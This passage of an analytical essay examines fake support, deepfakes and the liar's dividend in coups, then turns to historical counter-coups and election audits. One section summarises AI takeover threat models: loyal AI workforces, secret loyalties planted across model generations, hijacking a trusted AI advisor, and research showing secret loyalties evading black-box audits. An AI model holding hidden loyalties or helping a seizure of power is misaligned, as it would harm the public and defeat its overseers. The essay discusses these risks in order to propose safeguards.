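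The evidence on whether people discount apparent support enough is mixed. The readers who took ChatGPT's rephrasings of a false story as a sign of wider agreement did not. By contrast, the opposition-leaning Iran International (2026) reported that social media users in Iran questioned the authenticity of a state media video of a pro-government rally. But those who spotted the inconsistencies may well have distrusted the government already. Nobody seems to have tested whether soldiers discount enough. They know more about the army than the public does, but they have less time to check their information during a coup.

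### When people doubt real resistance

The same calculation applies if the officer sees a video of a real, huge march against a new junta. The video raises the officer's belief that opposition is broad from 30 to 66 percent if fakes are expensive, but only to 33 percent if they are cheap.

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named a related problem the "liar's dividend". As people learn that video can be convincingly faked, a person incriminated by a genuine recording can more credibly call it a fake. Warning the public about deepfakes therefore also makes false denials more believable. Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian leaders to benefit, since if people stop trusting what they see and hear, power goes to whoever has the most prominent voice.

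During Iran's protests in January 2026, when the government was restricting the internet, the watchdog NewsGuard found seven AI videos with about 3.5 million views in total. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of the government made them. One showed women smashing a vehicle that belonged to the Basij, a pro-government militia. DW analysed a pro-government fake that showed a vast crowd carrying an Iranian flag. Captions in languages such as Hindi and Arabic presented it as a rally for the government, presumably to foreigners.

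Defenders of the Iranian government then dismissed footage of its crackdown as fake, old or AI-generated (Global Voices, *Iran's internet blackout as media event*, 2026), although independent investigators and victims' families had confirmed both the footage and the victims' names. The opposition's own fakes probably made these denials more believable. Alimardani and Rigot argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) that every side in a war can use AI to replace documented facts with "permanent doubt".

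Tanzania's government made a similar denial after the election of 29 October 2025, when police shot people protesting against the exclusion of President Samia Suluhu Hassan's main opponents. CNN verified a video of dozens of bodies on the floor of a hospital morgue in Dar es Salaam. The health ministry called the video fake and did not answer CNN's detailed questions, according to News Trends' *CNN investigation shows Tanzania police fatally shooting protesters*. Piga Firimbi's *How disinformation was used to target protesters, activists and journalists in Tanzania* counted up to 30 hashtags and keywords in about two weeks that blamed the protesters or called reports of the killings fake or foreign-funded. The government had already survived the protests when the Centre for Information Resilience, a British group, checked images from them against drone and satellite footage and found that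 security forces had carried out "execution-style killings", as The Standard's *Execution-style killings in Tanzania election crackdown* (2026) reports.

Governments denied massacres long before AI, so these cases don't show that AI made the denials work. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) comes closest to measuring this. In its five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans saw real scandals involving politicians, followed in some cases by an invented statement from the politician that the story was false. When the scandal appeared as text, calling the story fake news won the politician more support than apologising or keeping silent. It worked no better than an ordinary denial in some comparisons, and it did not consistently make people doubt the scandal. Some supporters may only have wanted an excuse to stay loyal.

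In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation mostly failed to gain support when the evidence was on video. This is reassuring, but the experiments predate widely available, convincing AI video, and viewers may be readier to doubt a video now. The participants were also Americans judging politicians, and they had much less at stake than a soldier deciding whether to obey an order.

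Doubt about a genuine video can also help plotters. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been abroad for more than two months after a stroke, and Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that some people thought he was dead. He then looked stiff and hardly blinked in a New Year's video, which some of his rivals called a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong, according to ADF Magazine's *Concern Grows as Deepfakes Spread Misinformation* (2023). The coup failed. Analysts thought the video was probably authentic, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Schiff and colleagues write that the deepfake allegation helped spur the coup. But even if everyone had accepted the video as genuine, it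 would have given the soldiers almost the same excuse, because it showed a visibly ill president.

In general, though, doubt helps whoever benefits when people do nothing. In the example of the ten garrisons, a garrison that trusts no report keeps waiting. On the night of a coup, this waiting protects the government. Once the junta holds the palace, it protects the junta from anyone who might reverse the coup. A president who carries out a self-coup already holds the palace, so they have this protection from the start.

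### AI that replaces the supporters

All of this assumes that a seizure of power still needs people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, asks what would happen if it did not. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. They identify three risks:

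- **Loyal AI workforces.** Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, but AI systems that replace them could obey one person. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. If a military system follows both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which comes first, it may carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models covertly loyal to them. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that armies use.
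- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack military systems or build weapons.

In one scenario without robot soldiers, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell these officers, all at once, that the coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. This would be a much stronger version of Singh's "making a fact" than a flood of posts, because officers would already trust the source, and anyone who knew that their colleagues used it too could guess what they had just heard.

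If AI replaces soldiers and officials, public consent will matter less. Strikes and civil disobedience work because rulers need people to do their jobs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson says that a country with advanced AI would no longer need an empowered and healthy population to stay competitive. A ruler with such AI might not bother to hire crowds or invent supporters, so we could infer little about the likelihood of a takeover from an absence of fake support.

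However, consent would still matter earlier, when people decide whether to deploy the AI. Legislators have to pay for the robots, generals have to accept a command structure that answers to one person, and officials have to resign or be dismissed. In one of Forethought's examples, a president replaces government staff with loyal AI despite resignations and hostile press coverage, and judges let it happen. The president is popular, which probably matters a lot. A campaign to win support for deploying the AI would look like an ordinary argument about efficiency or national security, so it would be hard to recognise as preparation for a seizure of power.

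### Safeguards and objections

Forethought proposes rules for AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people the power to stop a takeover:

- Developers should make their AI obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. They should publish the documents that set out how their models are meant to behave.
- Auditors should be able to inspect the models, the training data and the code. Security should hold even against a company's own senior executives.
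- Armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup.
- Companies should share strong AI with several independent bodies, including auditors and legislators from different parties. Governments should avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

Two of its rules address manufactured consent directly. Government AI should not serve a party's interests, and AI systems should not subtly influence the people they talk to on behalf of someone else.

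One objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a takeover could remove these safeguards first. Forethought acknowledges that this is a real risk but replies that governments can't rewrite a supplier's terms by themselves, and that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would not act without an easy opening. The first reply seems weaker, because a president can threaten a supplier with lost contracts or a new law. But if Capozza is right that plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk, the safeguards should prevent some attempts even if a determined leader could remove them.

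Telling AI to obey the law would also protect less against a self-coup than against a coup by captains. An AI system that followed the most recent official document would have helped the junta in Myanmar, which had a signed emergency decree, and those in Guinea and Gabon, which had court rulings. Forethought acknowledges the problem and recommends testing models on a very large number of difficult cases, but no test can settle who is right when the institutions that interpret the law disagree or have come under new control.

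*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Forethought's explanation is that the people who would normally refuse, strike or report wrongdoing would no longer be in their jobs. But this depends on governments and armies handing most of those jobs to AI, and on nobody stopping them.

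Some of these risks have become more concrete since April 2025. Researchers have built the first test models with secret loyalties, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question the models rarely detected the loyalties, while checks of the training data worked well. Forethought had judged that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, but in April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations should have it, to use in securing their systems. Anthropic, a private company, made this decision without any agreed rules about who should have access. The exclusive access lasted only about two months, after which the public got a model of the same class, with safeguards.

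*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that AI companies use their most advanced systems internally first, and could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing. It recommends rules on who inside a company may use such systems, a board to oversee that use, and disclosure to government agencies.

### Where consent is the binding constraint

Junior officers plotting a coup mainly need other officers to cooperate, so easily faked public support does little for them. They would gain more from a convincing fake of a general endorsing the coup. A general who does this on television is believable because it is personally risky, and a fake carries no such risk. Once officers know that these endorsements can be faked, they will trust genuine broadcasts less too, and will rely more on telephone calls to people they know. A captain usually has fewer such people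 to call than a general does, so AI may favour senior plotters.

An elected leader who attempts a self-coup needs commanders, officials and judges, and often a party. Public support matters more in a self-coup than in a coup by junior officers, because it can win the leader a referendum or a majority in parliament and gives politicians in the leader's party more to lose by defecting. The leader also has years to build support and already has an audience. Cheap persuasion and fake supporters are therefore most useful to elected leaders. They may still not be enough, since public opinion did not overcome the refusal of commanders to join Bolsonaro's plot.

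AI that does officials' work bears more directly on a leader's need for their cooperation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six AI systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number plate readers and facial recognition vans. It found weak regulation, centralised personal data and human checks that were mostly a formality, in democracies as well as autocracies. None of the six is a tool for staging a coup. But if a self-coup fails when officials refuse to act, a leader faces fewer refusals where officials routinely approve whatever the software recommends.

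In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes a takeover by a head of state from one by the leaders of an AI company. Company leaders have no army or voters, so at first they depend on their employees, their investors and the governments that buy their systems. They mainly need to keep their control of the AI hidden, or at least unchallenged, until others can no longer take it away. Public consent matters less to them, as does the consent of soldiers if AI has replaced them. Preventing such a takeover therefore depends less on stopping fake support than on who can inspect the models and switch them off.

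### Whether opponents gain as much

Opponents of a seizure can use most of the same tools, including invented spokespeople, like the fighter the Tuareg separatists made up, and free models that can produce good arguments. So a junta probably has only a small advantage over its critics in writing and persuasion.

Governments can reach people far more easily than their opponents can. A government can restrict the internet, as Iran's did, or imprison people for sharing posts, as Burkina Faso's does, while its own broadcasters stay on air. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as an asymmetric ability of those in power to use AI to pursue more power. The paper also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of companies' use of language models through the developers' interfaces. A government that could pressure these three companies might therefore cut its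 opponents off from the best models, though the companies might also refuse to help the government.

The gap is much wider in hacking and weapons. Forethought thinks a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally strong AI, but it doesn't want everyone to have AI that can design weapons. It recommends sharing strategic tools widely, giving hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and having several government bodies supervise military tools. This would leave ordinary protesters without the most dangerous tools and dependent on those bodies to restrain one another.

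Opponents of a power grab also lose more than its leaders do when their own side's fakes are exposed. A junta caught inventing a rally can survive because it still has the army. If protesters are caught inventing a massacre, the junta can cite it the next time it calls genuine footage fake. Protesters will usually do better with a few recordings that include a name, place and time strangers can check.

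## How false claims of support were defeated during coups

Officers choose sides within hours on the night of a coup, so anyone who wants to counter the plotters' false claims of support has to do it almost immediately. Protesters have more time and can spend weeks proving that a recording is genuine.

In the example of the ten garrisons, plotters claimed that three had joined when only one had. Suppose the two falsely named garrisons are loyal, and one of them denies the claim on the radio. The rest still believe that two garrisons have risen, which is enough to bring in the pair that would join once two had, and the coup spreads across the country. It stalls only if both loyal garrisons deny the claim in time. Correcting false claims one by one may therefore achieve nothing. It is quicker for someone whom every garrison recognises to show that the plotters are not winning.

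Like a general's televised announcement of a coup, a denial of a false claim of support works best when everyone can hear it and it puts the speaker at risk.

### Spain, 1981

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 armed Civil Guards, members of a militarised police force, seized the lower house of Spain's parliament (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026, *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*). General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into Valencia. One of Tejero's captains told the hostages that the "competent military authority" would come, probably within half an hour, to decide what to do (Darias and Rodríguez Ortega, 2021, *Delivering a Coup D'état*).

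The plotters' most valuable claim was that King Juan Carlos supported them. According to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), Tejero, Milans del Bosch and General Alfonso Armada, a former tutor of the king, all said they spoke for him, but nobody has ever proved that they did.

Early that evening Sabino Fernández Campo, the secretary general of the royal household, phoned General Juste, who commanded the armoured division near Madrid. Juste asked whether Armada was at the palace, and Fernández Campo said he was neither there nor expected. "Ah, that changes the situation," Juste replied, according to Fernández Campo's testimony in Diario 16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981). Juste had presumably heard that Armada would be at the king's side. When Armada then offered to come and explain events, the king told him to stay at his post. If Armada had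 come, the plotters' claim would have looked true.

The king phoned the regional commanders and at 10:35 p.m. sent them an order to uphold the constitution, according to Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026). Soldiers had occupied the state broadcaster, but their colonel agreed to withdraw them after a call from the palace. At 1:14 a.m. the king appeared on television in a captain general's uniform. He said that any military measure needed the approval of the joint chiefs of staff, according to ABC's *Mensaje del Rey a los españoles* (1981). Every officer now knew that orders from Milans del Bosch were unauthorised, and that other officers knew it too. Eight minutes after the broadcast, the king sent Milans del Bosch a message ordering him to withdraw his troops. After speaking publicly, he wrote, "I can no longer turn back", and this commitment made the speech credible.

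Singh seems to give the king's broadcast too much credit in telling On the Media that it defeated the coup. Juste had changed his mind about six hours earlier, and Fernández Campo says that the king decided to go on television once he knew where the regional commanders stood. The coup also continued after the speech. At 4 a.m. the king was still telling Milans del Bosch that "this must end once and for all", according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*, and Tejero held parliament until about midday.

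Fernández Campo worked for the king and had reason to show him as decisive. The 153 documents that Spain released in February 2026 generally support his account but include no transcripts of the king's calls to the eleven regional commanders. The king wrote in his memoirs that half of the commanders favoured joining the coup but would not go against him, a claim nobody can verify. If he was right, loyalty mattered more than the commanders' estimates of who was winning, as it had in Tokyo in 1936. An unsigned document among the files, supposedly the plotters' review of their failure, lists leaving the king free as their first mistake.

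### Moscow, 1991, and Turkey, 2016

The Soviet plotters also left their main opponent free. On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, when in fact he was under guard at his holiday house in Crimea. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic two months earlier, drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside and read an appeal calling the takeover an illegal coup.

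The KGB took Ekho Moskvy, a new independent radio station, off the air several times, but the BBC and Radio Liberty kept broadcasting in Russian from abroad. Gorbachev followed events on a shortwave radio. State television mostly showed ballet, but that evening its main news programme included footage of Yeltsin on the tank.

The plotters did themselves a lot of damage at a televised press conference. Vice-President Gennady Yanayev's hands visibly trembled, and Tatyana Malkina, a 24-year-old reporter, asked the committee whether they understood that they had carried out a coup. Viewers could see that these men had little confidence, though Singh thinks that plotters gain by showing their faces.

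Some tank crews outside the parliament went over to Yeltsin on the first evening. On the second night, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building. They may simply have been unwilling to kill hundreds of civilians, and it isn't clear that they expected the coup to fail. The defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow the next morning. According to a review in The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported the coup. This slightly overstates their support, since the air force commander opposed it, but the plotters still had far more rank and firepower than Yeltsin. Yeltsin's call for a general strike got little response, and most of the country waited.

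On 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's army blocked bridges in Istanbul and attacked government buildings in Ankara. Shortly after midnight, soldiers made a newscaster on the state channel read a statement saying that the armed forces had taken power, without naming any of the plotters. About ten minutes later, President Erdoğan appeared by video call on CNN Türk, a private channel. The presenter, Hande Fırat, held her phone up to the camera while he told people to go to the squares and airports. The plotters did not shut down CNN Türk until after the call.

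During the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's religious authority had mosques nationwide broadcast prayers and appeals from their loudspeakers. The broadcasts reached people who weren't watching television, and the plotters would have found them very hard to silence. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, said on television that the plotters were a small group within the army. This was probably the most useful message for other officers, because he spoke under his own name and they could assume he knew how much support the plotters had. The opposition parties also condemned the coup, although many of their supporters disliked Erdoğan.

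By morning the coup had failed, and about 250 people had died, not counting the plotters. Singh argues that a bloody coup is a sign of weakness, since strong plotters rarely need to shoot, and that Turkey's earlier coups killed almost nobody. The plotters had also started hours early because they feared the intelligence service had discovered them, and loyal police fought them throughout the night. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. Gülen denied ordering the coup.

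### Seoul, 2024, and Berlin, 1920

South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 legislators demand it. When Yoon declared it at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, his opponents needed to gather 151 legislators to vote to lift it. The martial law command banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, but television channels stayed on the air. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly, asked people to gather there, and filmed himself climbing over the fence. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, also climbed the fence. The leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, publicly called the declaration wrong.

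The Assembly voted at about 1 a.m. while its staff held soldiers back with furniture and fire extinguishers. Woo insisted on following the formal procedure although colleagues urged him to hurry, which made it harder for Yoon to dispute the result. The vote gave soldiers who had been reluctant to use force a lawful reason to stop, and they soon began to leave. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving that order. He ended martial law about three and a half hours after the vote.

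Germany had hardly any broadcasting to seize in March 1920, when a naval brigade marched into Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, declared himself chancellor. Most of the army's senior commanders refused to fight fellow soldiers, so the government fled, eventually to Stuttgart. Before it left, its press chief issued a call for a general strike, signed with the names of President Friedrich Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers. Some of them soon said they had not approved it, but this hardly mattered because the trade unions called the strike themselves.

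Millions of people stopped work. Berlin lost its electricity, trams and newspapers, so everyone in the city could see that the new government was not in control. Kapp held the ministries, but senior officials refused his instructions, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. Some commanders in eastern Germany had declared their support for him, and others had been waiting to see who would win. After four days Berlin's security police, which had gone along with the coup, wanted him to resign, and he fled to Sweden.

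### Benin, 2025

Benin's coup attempt on 7 December 2025 is the weakest evidence that a counter-signal matters. Benin Web TV reports a timeline from Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tévoédjrè, who commands the Republican Guard. Armed men attacked the homes of two generals after 2 a.m. At about 5 a.m. mutineers attacked President Patrice Talon's residence, and the guard drove them off after 45 minutes of fighting. The mutineers went to the state television station only after this defeat.

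DW's *Benin* (2025) reports that mutineers in Benin announced on television that they had removed President Talon and appointed Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri to lead a military committee, before the signal went dead. A source close to the president told AFP that the mutineers were "a small group of people who only control the television". The interior minister announced that the army had foiled the coup, and Talon appeared on television that evening.

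Talon later said that every barracks had called within minutes to ask for orders (SaharaReporters, *President Talon Reveals How Benin Republic Foiled December 7 Coup*, 2025). The mutineers retreated to a base, where other soldiers phoned the government to say they were not involved. Talon said this was why he asked Nigeria for a precise air strike instead of using Benin's own heavier weapons. He had an obvious interest in making the army sound united. ECFR's *When the army comes knocking* argues that the attempt reflected growing discontent in the security forces. Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* gives much of the credit to Nigeria's intervention. By Talon's account, though, he asked for the strike around noon, when most of the army had already taken his side.

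The broadcast may have fooled some people, or at least made them hedge. Prosecutors accused a lieutenant colonel of glorifying crimes against state security after a message congratulating Tigri (Tognon, 2026, *Bénin : Un officier poursuivi après un message de félicitations à Pascal Tigri*). In July 2026 a court sentenced the journalist Angela Kpeidja to 24 months in prison, 12 of them suspended, for two Facebook posts she wrote during the coup attempt (Amoussou, 2026, *Coup d'État déjoué au Bénin*). Such sentences could make people afraid to report what they see during the next coup, including that it is failing.

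### What the cases share

| | Channels the plotters did not control | Who stayed free | Who could still meet | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Union networks | Ebert and the cabinet | The cabinet, in Stuttgart | Workers, officials, the central bank |
| Spain, 1981 | Private radio, newspapers, telephones | The king | Deputy ministers, at the interior ministry | Juste and most regional commanders |
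| Soviet Union, 1991 | Foreign radio, Ekho Moskvy at times | Yeltsin | The Russian parliament | Alpha officers, the air force commander |
| Turkey, 2016 | Private television, mosques, mobile phones | Erdoğan | Legislators, while jets bombed parliament | The First Army commander, the police |
| South Korea, 2024 | Nearly all of them | Lee, Woo and Han | The National Assembly | Commanders and soldiers |
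| Benin, 2025 | All but state television | Talon | The government and army command | The Republican Guard and most barracks |

This table includes only failed coups, so it cannot show that the four conditions defeat coups. Almost any failure also looks inevitable in hindsight. Some coups succeeded even though several of the conditions were present. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, doctors, teachers, bank staff and railway workers went on strike in enormous numbers, much as Germans had in 1920, but the army owned businesses and was willing to shoot, and it kept power. In Niger in 2023, Bazoum posted a defiant message from captivity and his foreign minister called for resistance on French television, but the army command sided with the plotters that day.

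Whether the leader stays free seems to matter most. The soldiers in Niger and Myanmar began by detaining the president, whereas the plotters in the table failed to hold any of the people their opponents looked to, except for Gorbachev. A coup can still fail with the leader detained, as the 2002 coup against Chávez did. Where loyal troops protect the leader, as in Benin, they probably explain both the leader's freedom and the coup's failure.

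The available evidence is also biased, because the most effective refusals may often leave little of it. Brazil's commanders, for example, refused Bolsonaro in private before a coup began, so there was no broadcast to credit.

Countering false claims of support most clearly changed the course of events in Spain, where a named general stopped believing such a claim during a phone call. In Turkey and the Soviet Union it probably helped, by bringing out crowds that soldiers would have had to shoot. In Benin, fighting had mostly decided the outcome before anyone could answer the mutineers.

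### Signals that someone could now forge

In 1981 the plotters could only say that the king was with them. Today they could play Juste a recording in the king's voice, or call him using an imitation of Fernández Campo's voice. The government could also forge a message, so officers may doubt a real one, and the plotters could easily dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the king opposes a coup, and then sees a video of him condemning it. If such a video is 90 percent likely to appear when the king opposes the coup, and forgers would produce one 60 percent of the time when he doesn't, the officer should now be 60 percent sure that he opposes it. The officer then calls the palace on a number they already had, and the palace confirms the video. If a confirmation is 90 percent likely when the king opposes the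 coup and 5 percent likely when he doesn't, because forgers would have to control the palace's phones, the officer should be 96 percent sure. Confirmation through a second channel is much stronger evidence than a better-looking video, provided that the same people do not control both channels.

Erdoğan's video call would be the easiest of these signals to forge today. The picture was small, and viewers could not tell where he was. Rumours on Twitter put him on a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. Software can now imitate a face and voice live, so answering a presenter's questions proves less than it did in 2016. His arrival at Istanbul's airport a few hours later, in front of a crowd, would still be convincing. Yeltsin's speech on the tank would be too, because foreign crews and many Muscovites saw it. A Soviet officer thousands of kilometres away, however, would have had to rely on several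 rival outlets reporting the same thing from the scene.

A televised address like Talon's would be less convincing if the government had a reason to hide the president's death or capture, as some Gabonese suspected in 2018. In that case, independent journalists could sit with the president and publish their own footage. Fact-checkers are too slow to provide similar evidence. DUBAWA's *Four ridiculous claims on coups in West Africa* describes a video from June 2025 in which a supposed military attaché said that conspirators had offered her €500,000 to kill Traoré. One detection tool put the probability of a deepfake at 98 percent, but by then the video had drawn thousands of reactions.

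Orders to commanders are easier to protect than speeches to the public. The king's 10:35 p.m. order would now need a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and any recipient can check. A signature would not help if the plotters captured the key along with the office, so signing should require more than one person. Most citizens would also have no way to check a signature in the middle of the night.

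The vote in Seoul would be hard to fake. A forger would need to fabricate the votes of 190 legislators from rival parties, dozens of livestreams from inside one building and an official record that matched them. But a forger might not need to fake the vote if a rumour could keep legislators at home. Lee later told CNN that when his wife showed him the video of Yoon declaring martial law, he told her it had to be a deepfake. He could check the news channels, which were all still on the air. Legislators could prepare for a night when those channels are off the air by agreeing on a second meeting place and a way to confirm a summons by phone.

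The German strike needed no authentication, because people in Berlin could see that the lights were out.

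## Checks that expose manufactured consent over the longer run

Anyone in Berlin in 1920 could see that Kapp was not in control, but people can't directly see a false vote count or a network of paid accounts. Exposing these takes records, and people who are free to collect and publish those records. The work takes days or years, so it rarely helps on the night of a coup, but a ruler who wants to stay in office has to withstand the exposure.

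### Independent counts

A parallel vote count is an independent tally of polling-station results that can expose a false official total. It works only if officials post or hand out results locally and there are enough volunteers to gather them. It can't show whether the campaign was fair.

In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos called an early election for 7 February 1986 and ran against Corazon Aquino. NAMFREL, a citizens' group with around half a million volunteers, did its own count, in which Aquino led by more than half a million votes with about 70 percent of precincts counted. The National Assembly declared Marcos the winner by 1.5 million votes. About thirty of the election commission's own computer operators had already walked out, saying that the public tally board did not match their figures.

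NAMFREL's count did not prove that Aquino had won. The missing precincts held around six million votes, several times her lead, and many of NAMFREL's volunteers plainly wanted her to win. The operators' walkout was harder to dismiss because they had worked for the commission and were taking a risk.

On 22 February the defence minister and the deputy chief of staff rebelled, after Marcos discovered a coup plot among the minister's officers. Cardinal Jaime Sin asked people on Radio Veritas, a Catholic station, to protect the rebels, and huge crowds blocked the army's tanks. Soldiers wrecked the station's main transmitter within a day, but its presenters found another. Marcos fled on 25 February. The officers had been plotting since before the election, so the count probably didn't cause the mutiny, but it gave the crowds a shared reason to treat Marcos as the loser.

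Chile's junta held a vote on 5 October 1988 on whether Pinochet should rule for eight more years. Unlike in the 1980 plebiscite, there was a voter roll, and opposition agents could watch the count. That night the interior ministry published early figures that favoured Pinochet, then slowed its releases. The opposition's own count and an independent sample count both showed "No" winning. Around 1 a.m. the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters outside the presidential palace that "No" seemed to have won. By Matthei's account, Pinochet then asked the junta for emergency powers and the other commanders refused. The official result was 54.7 percent for "No" and 43 percent for "Yes".

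The opposition had also received fifteen minutes of television a night in the last month of the campaign. González and Prem (2018), in *Can television bring down a dictator?*, combined surveys from before the vote with electoral data and found that exposure to television raised the opposition's vote, an effect that looks large compared with estimates from democracies. An earlier version (2017) also reports that firms linked to Pinochet lost stock market value once the campaigns began. Boas (2015), in *Voting for Democracy*, compared similar voters in a survey taken after the vote and found that the "No" advertising had moved votes, while Pinochet's had no discernible effect.

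Television probably widened a lead that already existed. *El efecto de las predisposiciones políticas y las condiciones sociales* (Morales and Rubilar, 2017) shows that "No" led by 37.7 to 33.2 percent in November 1987, ten months before the television slots began. Support for "No" rose from 40.6 percent in August 1988 to 53.3 percent a week before the vote. But the last poll put "Yes" at 20.2 percent, less than half its share of the actual vote. Many of Pinochet's voters were apparently hiding their views by then, so part of the swing may have been a change in what people would tell pollsters.

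Venezuela's opposition produced much better evidence than NAMFREL had. On 28 July 2024 President Nicolás Maduro stood against Edmundo González, the opposition's third choice after the authorities blocked the first two. Just after midnight the electoral council announced that Maduro had won by 51.2 to 44.2 percent. It has never published results by polling station.

Each Venezuelan voting machine prints a results sheet with a digital signature and a code that a phone can read, and party agents are entitled to copies. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* reports that opposition leader María Corina Machado announced a day after the polls closed that her coalition had more than two-thirds of the sheets. The coalition soon posted scans from 24,533 of the 30,026 polling stations. On those sheets González had 7,156,462 votes and Maduro 3,241,461.

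The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) considers the worst case for González, in which all 3,576,544 registered voters at the polling stations with missing tally sheets had voted for Maduro. González would still have won by 50.2 to 47.8 percent, so the tally sheets and the official result cannot both be right.

The government responded that the opposition had forged the sheets. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) covers a small sample of them, all of which had the original security features, though the panel did not review the vote totals. The Carter Center adds that the photographs of the sheets varied in quality, as they would if thousands of volunteers had used their own phones. The council could have settled the matter by publishing its own copies. Instead, it blamed a cyberattack and then cancelled the audit that could have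 found evidence of one.

The council's first announcement also looks odd. It implied 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for the others. To the nearest vote, these are exactly 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 percent of the total. One-tenth of a percent was about 10,000 votes, so in a real count, one candidate's votes would match a tenth of a percent this exactly about once in 10,000 times, and two candidates' votes would both do so about once in 100 million. Someone may have calculated the votes from rounded percentages, which would be careless rather than fraudulent, but the council has never released the underlying figures.

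None of this removed the government. The security forces stayed loyal and, by the rights group Foro Penal's count, made more than 1,500 arrests in just over three weeks. González went into exile, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025 although many governments refused to recognise his win. He lost office only when American forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. In October she promised elections under a "revamped" electoral authority (Xinhua, 2026, *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections*) but set no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*).

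The proof from Caracas was the strongest of the three but had the least effect. Commanders in Manila and Santiago broke with the ruler, but those in Caracas did not.

### Courts and cancelled elections

A court can compel evidence that journalists can't get, order a new vote or, as Brazil's did, punish plotters afterwards. It needs judges the ruler doesn't control and evidence it can publish. Romania's Constitutional Court had the power to act but has struggled to convince people that it used that power properly.

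Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, came first in Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 percent. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, $381,000 in payments from one user to people promoting Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted attacks on election systems. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the run-off, the court annulled the whole election, acting on its own initiative according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

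The notes were fairly good evidence of hidden promotion and undeclared money, and much weaker evidence of who was responsible. They compared the campaign's methods with Russian ones but did not trace it to Moscow. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the notes contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". The Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors said they had found a Russian influence campaign. They also charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to stir up violence after the annulment, which he denies.

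Nobody has shown how many votes the promotion moved. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the promotion would have had to supply roughly one in six of his votes to put him in the run-off. That is plausible for a little-known candidate, but the court did not establish it.

The objection that the annulment was itself an abuse has real force. Judges cancelled more than nine million votes four days after confirming them, relied heavily on secret-service notes, and gave the winner no proper hearing. The decision also kept the outgoing president in office for about seven weeks past the end of his term. A ruler who wanted to escape defeat could copy every step. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out when such a step is acceptable:

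- Voters must be able to trust that their vote is final, so a court may cancel an election only in exceptional circumstances, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025).
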